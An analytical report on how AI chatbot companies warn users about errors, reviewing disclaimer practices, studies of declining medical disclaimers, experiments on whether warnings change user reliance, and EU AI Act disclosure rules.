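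| ChatGPT accuracy page | Quotations, citations, recent events | None | Patterns in training data, cut-off date | Check sources, use search | No |
| Gemini overview | Cultures, genders, religions and ethnic groups, in general terms | None | Gaps and biases in training data, word prediction | None on checking answers | No |
| Claude help page | Current events, quotations | None | Out-of-date training | Check sources, don't rely on Claude alone | No |
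| Copilot transparency note | Gender, race, gay people, other languages, accents | None | Biased training data, safety filters | Double-check facts | No |
| Copilot terms of use | None | None | Unreliable sources | Don't rely on it for important advice | No |
| GPT-5 system card | Languages, social groups | Test scores | Little on training data | Little | No |

The disclaimer inside the product is the only notice users see without looking for it, and it is also the least informative. A user who wants to know how well ChatGPT handles Yoruba would have to find the system card, understand the test and know which model they were using. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* describes disclaimers inside the product as part of the company's effort to be as transparent as possible about limitations, but a disclaimer that is the same for everyone can't do much to help the users who face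 the highest error rates.

A short warning could still contain a number. A product built on the 2022 version of Whisper could have told Icelandic speakers: "In our tests, 38 words in 100 were wrong, compared with 4 in English." Software can usually detect the language, so each user would need to see only one such sentence. Results depend on the test, and the company would have to update the sentence with every new model. A chatbot also handles too many kinds of task for a single error rate to describe it. But a rough figure for the user's own language would be more useful than none.

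### The fall in medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also put a caution inside an answer, where it can be tailored to the question. In medicine, statements that a model is not a medical professional or that its answers cannot replace professional advice have almost disappeared. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025), a study led from Stanford, counted how often models made these statements.

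The researchers collected 500 medical questions that people commonly type into search engines and health websites, with 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health, and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models released since 2022 each question three times, then searched the answers for disclaimers by software and by hand.

| Year of the models' release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
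|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The trend is clear, but each year's figure depends heavily on a few models. The 2022 figure comes entirely from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 average comes mostly from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. If the average counts the nine models equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most developers had nearly stopped including these disclaimers a year earlier than the averages suggest. Of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

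Even the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rarely included disclaimers where they were most useful. It attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can quickly cause serious harm.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and the average over the four 2025 models is about 10%. The disclaimer rate for images therefore fell by about half, and almost all the disclaimers in 2025 came from Gemini.

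Models that interpreted the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This may be only because both changed over time, since newer models are generally more accurate and also give fewer disclaimers. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that disclaimers declined because better models need fewer of them. The researchers could not determine what changed inside the models, because developers don't publish how they build such safety features.

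### A later count, with a broader definition

The study did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) did count it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, and their results were very different. In July 2025 they put 227 real patients' questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms got worse, and more than 99% contained a disclaimer, such advice or both.

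The two results are compatible because a model can stop writing "I am not a doctor" and still write "see a doctor". The second is probably more useful because the patient learns what to do. But it doesn't indicate that the rest of the answer may be wrong. Someone who reads three confident paragraphs about a rash, followed by a suggestion to make an appointment, may well trust the paragraphs and decide not to see a doctor.

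The choice of questions also favours a high figure. Reis and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions and excluded 773, keeping only those from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them. Telling such a person to see a doctor is an obvious answer, but it is less obvious for many of the questions in the Stanford-led study, such as whether two drugs are safe together.

Advice that appears in nearly every answer also does little to separate serious cases from minor ones. The researchers judged that 77 of the 227 questions described problems suitable for self-care or a later check, yet three of the four models mostly told these patients to see a professional too. All four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent problems, but not reliably. Forty questions described conditions that needed timely or urgent attention in person, but GPT-4o recommended urgent help in only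 23 of its 227 answers. Two of those 23 answers were to patients with minor problems, so at least 19 of the 40 more serious cases did not get that recommendation. The ratings are approximate because GPT-4o assigned them, and it agreed only moderately with doctors on some models' answers.

Companies have said little in public about the change. When reporters asked in April 2026 about the quality of chatbots' medical answers, OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and xAI and DeepSeek did not respond, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic replied that Claude is trained to acknowledge its limits on medical questions, and that the company's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review any AI-assisted diagnosis or decision about care. The claim about training is hard to reconcile with a disclaimer rate of 1.8%, unless Anthropic counts referrals, which Claude Sonnet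 4 gave very often. The review requirement may work in a clinic, but a person who asks Claude about a lump at midnight has no professional to review the reply.

In *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the Stanford-led study, suggests to O'Donnell that companies may drop disclaimers to win trust, because people who worry less about false advice use the product more. This is plausible, but he is guessing at the companies' motives from outside. Developers may also have removed the disclaimers unintentionally, by training models on the preferences of raters who found them tiresome.

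### What companies disclose about training data

A user who knew what data a chatbot was trained on could guess some of its weak points without being warned, but companies publish little about that data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no criteria. Twenty of these concern training data, including its main sources, its size, the mix of languages and whether any outsider has access to it. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least, along with computing power and the use and effects of their models.

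The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. In their summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers interpret the results as a sign that the industry is withholding key information.

The drop of 17 points probably overstates the decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers replaced some of the criteria and set a higher standard for others. They also added companies with low scores, such as xAI. But some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues found other cases in which a company had stopped disclosing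 something.

The index is a better guide to how much companies disclose than to how useful those disclosures are. A company gets a mark for publishing the mix of languages in its training data, which would help an Icelandic speaker guess how well a model might work for them, but no separate mark for publishing error rates in Icelandic. The 2025 edition also merged its section on limitations into a broader one on risks, so a high score may not mean that a company has described where its model is unreliable. The researchers found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. This makes published accuracy figures harder to trust, because a model may do well on questions that were in its training data.

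### Reasons for brevity, and replies

Competition is one reason companies keep details of their training data secret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition and safety as reasons for not explaining how it had constructed the training data. A good mix of data is expensive to develop, and if a company published its method, a rival could copy it for almost nothing.

The risk of lawsuits gives companies another reason, and a strong one, not to disclose their training sources. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case brought by authors whose books it had used. A company that lists its sources makes it easier for other rights holders to work out whether they have a claim. Wan and colleagues would call this a strong argument for disclosure.

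IBM's score shows that a developer can disclose far more and stay in business. But IBM, like the other two top scorers, sells mainly to other companies, which can ask questions before they sign a contract. People who use a free chatbot don't have that bargaining power. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest. They suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

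If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, a user who checks every answer will usually find nothing wrong, and may stop checking and stop reading the warning. This effect, called warning fatigue, is a reasonable objection to putting a long disclaimer on every answer. It is a poor defence of the current practice of showing the same line every time, because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer that varies with the seriousness of the question and the potential for harm. A stricter reading of the fatigue argument would favour warnings only on the answers most likely to be wrong.

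In reply to the companies, Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell that they hope people will use chatbots rationally, but that leaving users to judge the answers frees a company from the obligation to give correct advice. Telling users to "Check important info" does shift that work to them. Users can check a date in a minute, but few can check a chatbot's reading of an X-ray, and the patients who need one are those who can't read the X-ray themselves.

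Help pages contain no error rates, and trade secrets and copyright claims don't explain the omission. A company could publish how often its chatbot gets questions wrong in Icelandic without naming its training sources or revealing how it trained the model. It may fear bad publicity, or that a rival will quote the figure in an advertisement. Companies would have less reason to fear this if every large provider had to publish results from the same test.

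## Experiments on whether warnings change what users do

More detailed notices would help only if users acted on them. A good notice makes people less likely to accept a system's wrong answers without making them less likely to accept its right ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and its users accept 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. The table shows how two invented notices might change which answers users accept. A good decision means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

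| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | All answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 72 | 18 | 90 | 74 |
| Notice A | 64 | 16 | 80 | 68 |
| Notice B | 72 | 8 | 80 | 84 |

Users accept ten fewer answers with either notice, so a survey about trust could easily show the same drop for both. But notice A leaves users worse off than no notice, because it makes them equally wary of all answers, most of which are right. With notice B, the ten additional answers they reject are all wrong.

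Notice A could still be worth using where errors are dangerous. It prevents users from accepting two wrong answers but makes them reject eight right ones. It therefore reduces harm overall if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for drug doses but unlikely for film trivia.

### Doubting, checking and relying

A user has to take several steps between reading a warning and making a better decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots and similar tools, separates three things that studies often treat as one. Doubt ("skepticism" in the review) is recognising that an answer may be wrong. Checking is comparing the answer with another source. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the user decides.

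A user can doubt a chatbot's advice, check it or reject it without doing the other two. A patient may doubt a clinic chatbot's advice about a tablet, find the leaflet too long to read and take the tablet anyway. Another may check wrong advice on a website that contains the same error. A third may dislike chatbots and ignore good advice without checking it.

All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. So when a warning has no effect, it is often unclear whether people missed it, believed it but didn't check, or checked and failed to find the error.

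### Tests of general warnings

General warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to introduce, but Blanchard and colleagues conclude that these warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed.

In October 2023, researchers in Germany tested a warning about a chatbot's data. They asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation with a fictional chatbot, but half first read a notice that its data sources were unknown and that the quality of its information might be poor.

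The notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. People rated the chatbot as slightly less objective when they saw the notice, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. The sample gave a 92% chance of detecting an effect of that minimum size, so the study probably didn't miss a large effect. People's ratings were much more closely related to their existing attitudes towards chatbots than to the notice.

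Many participants may not have taken in the notice, since 55% failed a question about what they had learned about the chatbot's data sources. Excluding them did not substantially change the results, so inattention is not the whole explanation. The researchers also suggest that the notice was too general, or that the advice matched what people already believed.

A bigger limitation of the design is that everything the chatbot wrote was correct, so any loss of trust would have been in correct answers. The experiment could show whether the notice changed people's opinions, but not whether it helped them judge when to rely on the chatbot.

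*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the kind of warning that ChatGPT displays. According to Blanchard and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help diagnose patients' conditions, and those who saw the warning followed ChatGPT's advice about as much as those who didn't. This is discouraging, because medical students know more than most users about what a wrong diagnosis looks like. But they may already have known that ChatGPT makes mistakes, in which case they learned nothing new from the warning.

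A warning can also reduce trust without protecting people from false claims. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spearing and co-authors, who tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims written by AI. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them just as much, so measuring only trust would have made the warning look effective.

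Todkar (2026) raises the opposite concern in *The Transparency Trap*, that a disclaimer may make people overconfident by making an AI system seem honest. In the study, 52 people, mostly young and highly educated, rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Average trust was 3.94 out of 5.

The evidence for overconfidence comes from written comments. One respondent, for example, said the disclaimer increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. The ratings add little to this evidence. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.40 when it was in bold and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, and differences between the placements were not statistically significant. A missing disclaimer can't influence anyone, so the question probably didn't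 measure what it was meant to. Todkar's idea is plausible, but the study is too small and relies too heavily on self-reports to establish it.

### A disclaimer that helped on one task

The best evidence for a standing disclaimer comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They recruited 400 people online and asked each to answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in each of two photographed jars. People first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

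One group saw the plain advice. A second saw the same advice, with a disclaimer in which the researchers asked them to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. For a third, the researchers highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth got advice that only implied an answer, so that people had to work it out.

The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column is the share of good advice people followed divided by the share of bad advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means they could not tell the two apart.

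| Version of the advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

With the disclaimer, people followed less bad advice and slightly more good advice, as a good notice should lead them to do. The other two versions cut reliance on bad advice further, but also reduced reliance on good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (*p* = 0.04).

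The improvement did not carry over to the jars. If following advice means moving more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer reduced the share of good advice people followed from 80% to 74% and the share of bad advice from 61% to 53%. The ratio of the first share to the second barely changed, from 1.32 to 1.38, which is much closer to the result for notice A than for notice B.

The result for the logic questions could also be luck. Bo and colleagues compared three versions with the plain advice on four measures, one for the logic questions and three for the jars, for 12 tests of the ratio. If none of the versions had an effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The real chance is lower because the three measures for the jars overlap, but a single p-value of 0.04 is still weak evidence. People's final accuracy on the logic questions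 did not differ significantly between the plain advice and any other version.

The disclaimer asked people to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources. It could only have worked by making people think again, which is much harder with a question about a drug than with a logic puzzle. Everyone had also answered on their own first, which probably made them more careful than someone who goes straight to a chatbot. Each person saw the disclaimer only four times.

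Bo and colleagues also asked people how confident they were before and after the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly, so how certain users feel is a poor guide to when they should check. The disclaimer seems to have helped a little here too. Among people who followed the advice, those who saw the disclaimer gained less confidence from bad advice than from good advice.

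### Who checks when checking is easy

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let 199 participants open other browser tabs, as most chatbot users can, and recorded which pages they visited. Participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web search button below it. The chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three. For example, when asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, it answered either the Champawat tigress, which is correct, or the *Anopheles* mosquito.

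Most people checked either all six answers or none. 82 people visited at least one website that was not an AI tool for every question, 63 never did, and 54 did for only some questions. People who trusted chatbots less in general were more likely to check, and so were people who thought a question would be hard for the chatbot. Whether an answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

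People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot also tended to reject its answer whether it was right or wrong, so their doubt did not reliably help them spot errors. Half the participants used a version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people who used a neutral version, so a friendly tone could work against a warning on the same screen.

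Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy, although consulting other AI tools was. Websites may not have helped because the researchers chose the questions partly for having conflicting answers online. A web search would probably help more with simpler facts. Real users may check less than these participants, who had installed software to record their browsing and had a search button in front of them. The link with trust is uncertain because people rated their trust after the task, when their experience with the chatbot could have affected it.

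Yazan and colleagues did not test a warning, but their results suggest why "check important info" might achieve little. People who always check don't need the advice, and those who never check have probably seen it many times. People who check only some answers need to know which ones to check, and the warning doesn't tell them.

### Doubt about particular answers

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself, and its wording strongly affects whether people rely on that answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer to a trivia question 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". Such phrases help users only if the chatbot expresses doubt about answers that are likely to be wrong.

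*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers, chosen at random regardless of accuracy, began with an expression of uncertainty, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

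Overall, people who saw AI answers without uncertainty phrases got 63.9% of the questions right. First-person uncertainty raised this to 72.8%, which was statistically significant, while the impersonal version raised it to 67.9%, which was not. People without AI did best, at 74.2%. The next table divides the results by whether the AI was right.

| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
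|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without doubt | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with doubt | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without doubt | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with doubt | 83.1% | 48.0% |

(For people without AI, the columns refer to the questions that the AI answered rightly or wrongly for the others.)

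Since the doubt was random, it gave people no information about which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting them to check other sources, which can separate right answers from wrong ones. In the first-person group, people did their own internet search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt, compared with 23% of the others.

The benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the first-person group, doubt lowered accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. With effects of that size, doubt expressed at random helps only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong. For the impersonal wording, the break-even point is about 43%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that a hedge that helped users of a system that was wrong half the time could lower accuracy for users of one that is wrong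 5% of the time.

The first-person wording also made people less willing to use the system again. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no expression of uncertainty. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that worked best. Neither wording significantly changed people's belief that the system was trustworthy, which is some evidence against Todkar's suggestion that admitting uncertainty increases trust.

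Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues examined what happens when a model's wording matches its confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). In the study, 301 people estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, which suggests that the explanations conveyed very little of the models' information about their own reliability.

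In a second experiment, the answers began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure, and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the wording matched the model's confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

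However, the researchers showed each question with every kind of wording to different people, then selected the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. No group of people used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. A university summary (UC Irvine, 2025) describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence, which makes the experiment sound more like a test of a working system than it was.

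People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate either. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the internet, which may be why doubt improved their answers.

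Wording matched to a model's confidence also can't reveal errors the model makes confidently, such as the unanimous errors Tan and colleagues found. If the model is overconfident about one group's questions, "I am sure" will mislead that group more than others.

A chatbot can make its answers easier to check instead of expressing doubt. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with the help of an AI system and could easily inspect the evidence behind its verdicts. They consistently used the evidence to check the system, but used it less when the system also explained its verdict in words. They went back to the evidence when an explanation seemed flawed. Blanchard and colleagues report a similar contrast from a later study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance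 on wrong ones. A fluent explanation may make people feel that they have already checked the answer.

### Why a constant warning does so little

A warning that appears under every answer can't help a user decide which answers to doubt. If 5 in 100 answers are wrong and every answer has the same warning, an answer with the warning still has a 5% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that a chatbot flags 80% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. It will flag about 13.5 answers in 100, and 4 of those will be wrong, so a flagged answer has about a 30% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one about 1%. A user who checks only the flagged answers can catch 80% of the errors.

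People may sensibly ignore the standard line because following it takes so long. On the same numbers, if checking an answer takes two minutes, a user who follows the advice will spend about 40 minutes for each error found, compared with about 7 minutes with the flags. Avoiding an error in a pub quiz or a recipe may not be worth 40 minutes of checking. Bo and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their finding that people used advice less when they had to work out the answer it implied.

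Warning fatigue is the third likely cause, but there is little direct evidence for it. Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best on new or occasional users because of this fatigue. That is reasonable, but none of these experiments followed the same people for weeks or months. For AI texts, the disclaimer's reported influence was 3.11 with a banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer, which Todkar interprets as a sign that people overlook banners. The 0.01 difference could just as well mean that the question failed to measure influence. In the German experiment, many people failed to recall a notice they had seen only once, so repetition can't be the only reason people overlook warnings.

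### The case for keeping it

A standing warning is still worth having, mainly because it takes users so little time. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't, while people who had to work out implied answers took much longer. A company can put a warning under the chat box and also flag doubtful answers or link to sources.

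These studies found no significant effect, but warnings may still have one that the studies missed. If a warning improved one decision in 200, an experiment with 400 people would almost certainly miss it, but the same improvement across hundreds of millions of users would mean a great many better decisions. Warnings may also matter most to people who don't yet know that chatbots invent things. About 70% of the participants in Bo and colleagues' study already used chatbots at least once a month, so it provides limited evidence about beginners.

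Removing the line could do harm of its own, since users might take its disappearance as a sign that the chatbot had stopped making mistakes. And people arguably have a right to know that a product is unreliable, whatever they do with the information. (Whether the line also protects the company in court is a separate question.)

None of this justifies relying on a disclaimer alone. An organisation that displays one usually also advertises its system as reliable, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that marketing can suppress the doubt the disclaimer is supposed to create.

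### Notices that name a group or language

None of these experiments tested a notice that named an affected group or language, such as a warning to Icelandic speakers that a system makes more errors in Icelandic. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject matter to see whether people are more careful with topics they know to be risky. The closest result they describe comes from Cabrera and co-authors, who told people which kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. This helped people spot errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three tasks.

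Warning users that a chatbot is less reliable in their language would probably help. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time in English and 40% in another language, and that expressions of doubt affect its users as first-person uncertainty affected participants in Kim and colleagues' study. Adding doubt to the answers would lower English speakers' accuracy by about 2.4 percentage points and raise the other group's by about 1.6. Showing the warning only in the second language would limit it to the users who benefit, whereas showing it to everyone would mostly reach people it makes slightly worse off.

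Such a notice would not tell someone who uses the chatbot only in Icelandic which answers to check, because the same line would appear under every answer. It would be more useful to a bilingual person, who could ask again in English, or to a clinic deciding whether to use the system to transcribe consultations. It might also drive people away from a tool that would still have helped them, as notice A does.

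An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could randomly assign speakers of a poorly served language to see no warning, the standard warning, or a warning that gives the AI's error rate in their language. They would then give everyone a realistic mix of right and wrong answers and count how many of each people doubted, checked and accepted.

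## What the law requires of notices, and what a notice excuses

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's training-data law requires a chatbot company to tell Icelandic speakers how often its product is wrong in Icelandic. Both laws make companies disclose information about their data, but mostly in forms that suit regulators, business customers and copyright holders. Courts have begun to decide whether a warning protects a company when somebody sues over a false answer, and two of the best-known rulings reached opposite conclusions.

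### Representative data in high-risk systems

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its most detailed rules cover systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, education, biometrics and law enforcement, and systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The classification depends largely on the purpose the developer intends, so a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a user asks it a medical question.

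According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended text, the data for training and testing a high-risk system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health or rights, and take steps to reduce them. They must address their assumptions about what the data measure. The US care-management algorithm went wrong on this point by treating cost as a measure of need. Developers must also consider the setting in which people will use the system, so a skin-cancer classifier trained on Austrian and Australian images might need different data for a clinic with many darker-skinned patients.

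The article doesn't define "sufficiently". If the data only has to match the population, a model that complies may still do much worse for a small group. But the data must also have "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups the system is meant for, which could require including more of a small group than its share of the population.

Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as patients' ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict safeguards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amends the Act, extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems. This removes one obstacle to measuring error rates by group, although a dataset with no record of skin tone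 still has to be labelled or replaced.

Article 10 does not require developers to tell anyone what they find. A company could discover that its data contain very few elderly women, decide that the gap is tolerable, and comply without telling elderly women about it.

### Instructions that go to the buyer

Disclosure comes under Article 13. The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers to give deployers clear instructions for use, which must include:

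- the system's intended purpose;
- its expected accuracy, and known circumstances that could affect it;
- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups;
- "when appropriate", relevant information about the training and test data;
- the measures for human oversight.

Suppose an employer buys software that transcribes and scores job interviews. The provider would have to state the software's overall accuracy, say 92%, but would have to disclose much higher error rates for applicants with aphasia or a second-language accent only "when appropriate". The article does not explain when that is, so a provider could claim that such figures are not appropriate for a hiring tool, though that claim would be hard to defend.

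The applicant is neither provider nor deployer, so Article 13 gives them no right to see any of this. It makes sense to inform the employer first, since it can have a person check the transcripts or refuse to buy the software. But an applicant who knew about the error rate could ask for a written interview, and an employer who has already paid for the software has little reason to suggest one.

### What developers of general-purpose models must disclose

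Separate rules apply to models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of these models to provide information to three audiences. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation, including test results. Companies that build products on a model must receive enough information to understand its "capabilities and limitations". The public gets a summary of the content used for training. Developers of some open models are exempt from the first two duties but must still publish the training summary.

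The public, which has the least expertise, therefore learns where the training data came from, while regulators and companies get information about how well the model works. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the public summary is meant to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights, so it was not designed as a warning. The FAQ also mentions consumer protection and non-discrimination, but the summary's contents mostly suit copyright holders. Developers must describe their datasets, name their web crawlers and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, though small companies may list fewer. They need only give broad ranges for the amount of text, video or audio.

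A user could still learn something from a good summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes one for Bielik, a Polish model, which mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. A Kashubian speaker can infer that the model was trained on some Kashubian, but not whether it answers well in that language.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

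The EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems because, according to the amending law, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. The dates below come mainly from White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* and the Commission's answers about public summaries.

| Duty | Who must tell whom | Position in December 2026 |
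|---|---|---|
| Representative data (Article 10) | Nobody, under this article | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider tells deployer | Postponed to the same dates |
| Disclosing that a user is dealing with AI (Article 50) | Company tells user | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Summary of training content (Article 53) | Model developer tells the public | In force since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

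Models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not need a summary until 2 August 2027. Some high-risk systems already on sale when their rules take effect will also get a grace period, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Article 50 contains the only duty in the table that requires a notice to ordinary users while they are using the AI. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that companies must disclose when users are interacting with AI and mark content that AI has generated or altered. For a chatbot, a label reading "AI assistant" can meet the first requirement. Knowing that an answer comes from AI may make some people more careful, but the label doesn't have to mention errors.

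### How companies have written their summaries

Large developers were slow to publish training summaries. In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish them took effect, Blankvoort and colleagues found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as a training summary.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seem to need one and lack it. The count of 46 is preliminary. It includes GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, but OpenAI may not owe a separate summary if that model is a modest variation on GPT-5.6 Luna, which has one.

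The lab grades each summary for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it). All six of OpenAI's graded summaries got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Google's two got C+ and C. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus model got A for transparency and A+ for usefulness.

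These grades do not establish that any company broke the law, because the lab counts optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward companies that go beyond the minimum. A company that trains only on licensed data also has less to disclose, so it can get a high grade more easily. But some omissions are harder to excuse. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no company had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. It also reports that OpenAI's summary was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from the company's model documentation.

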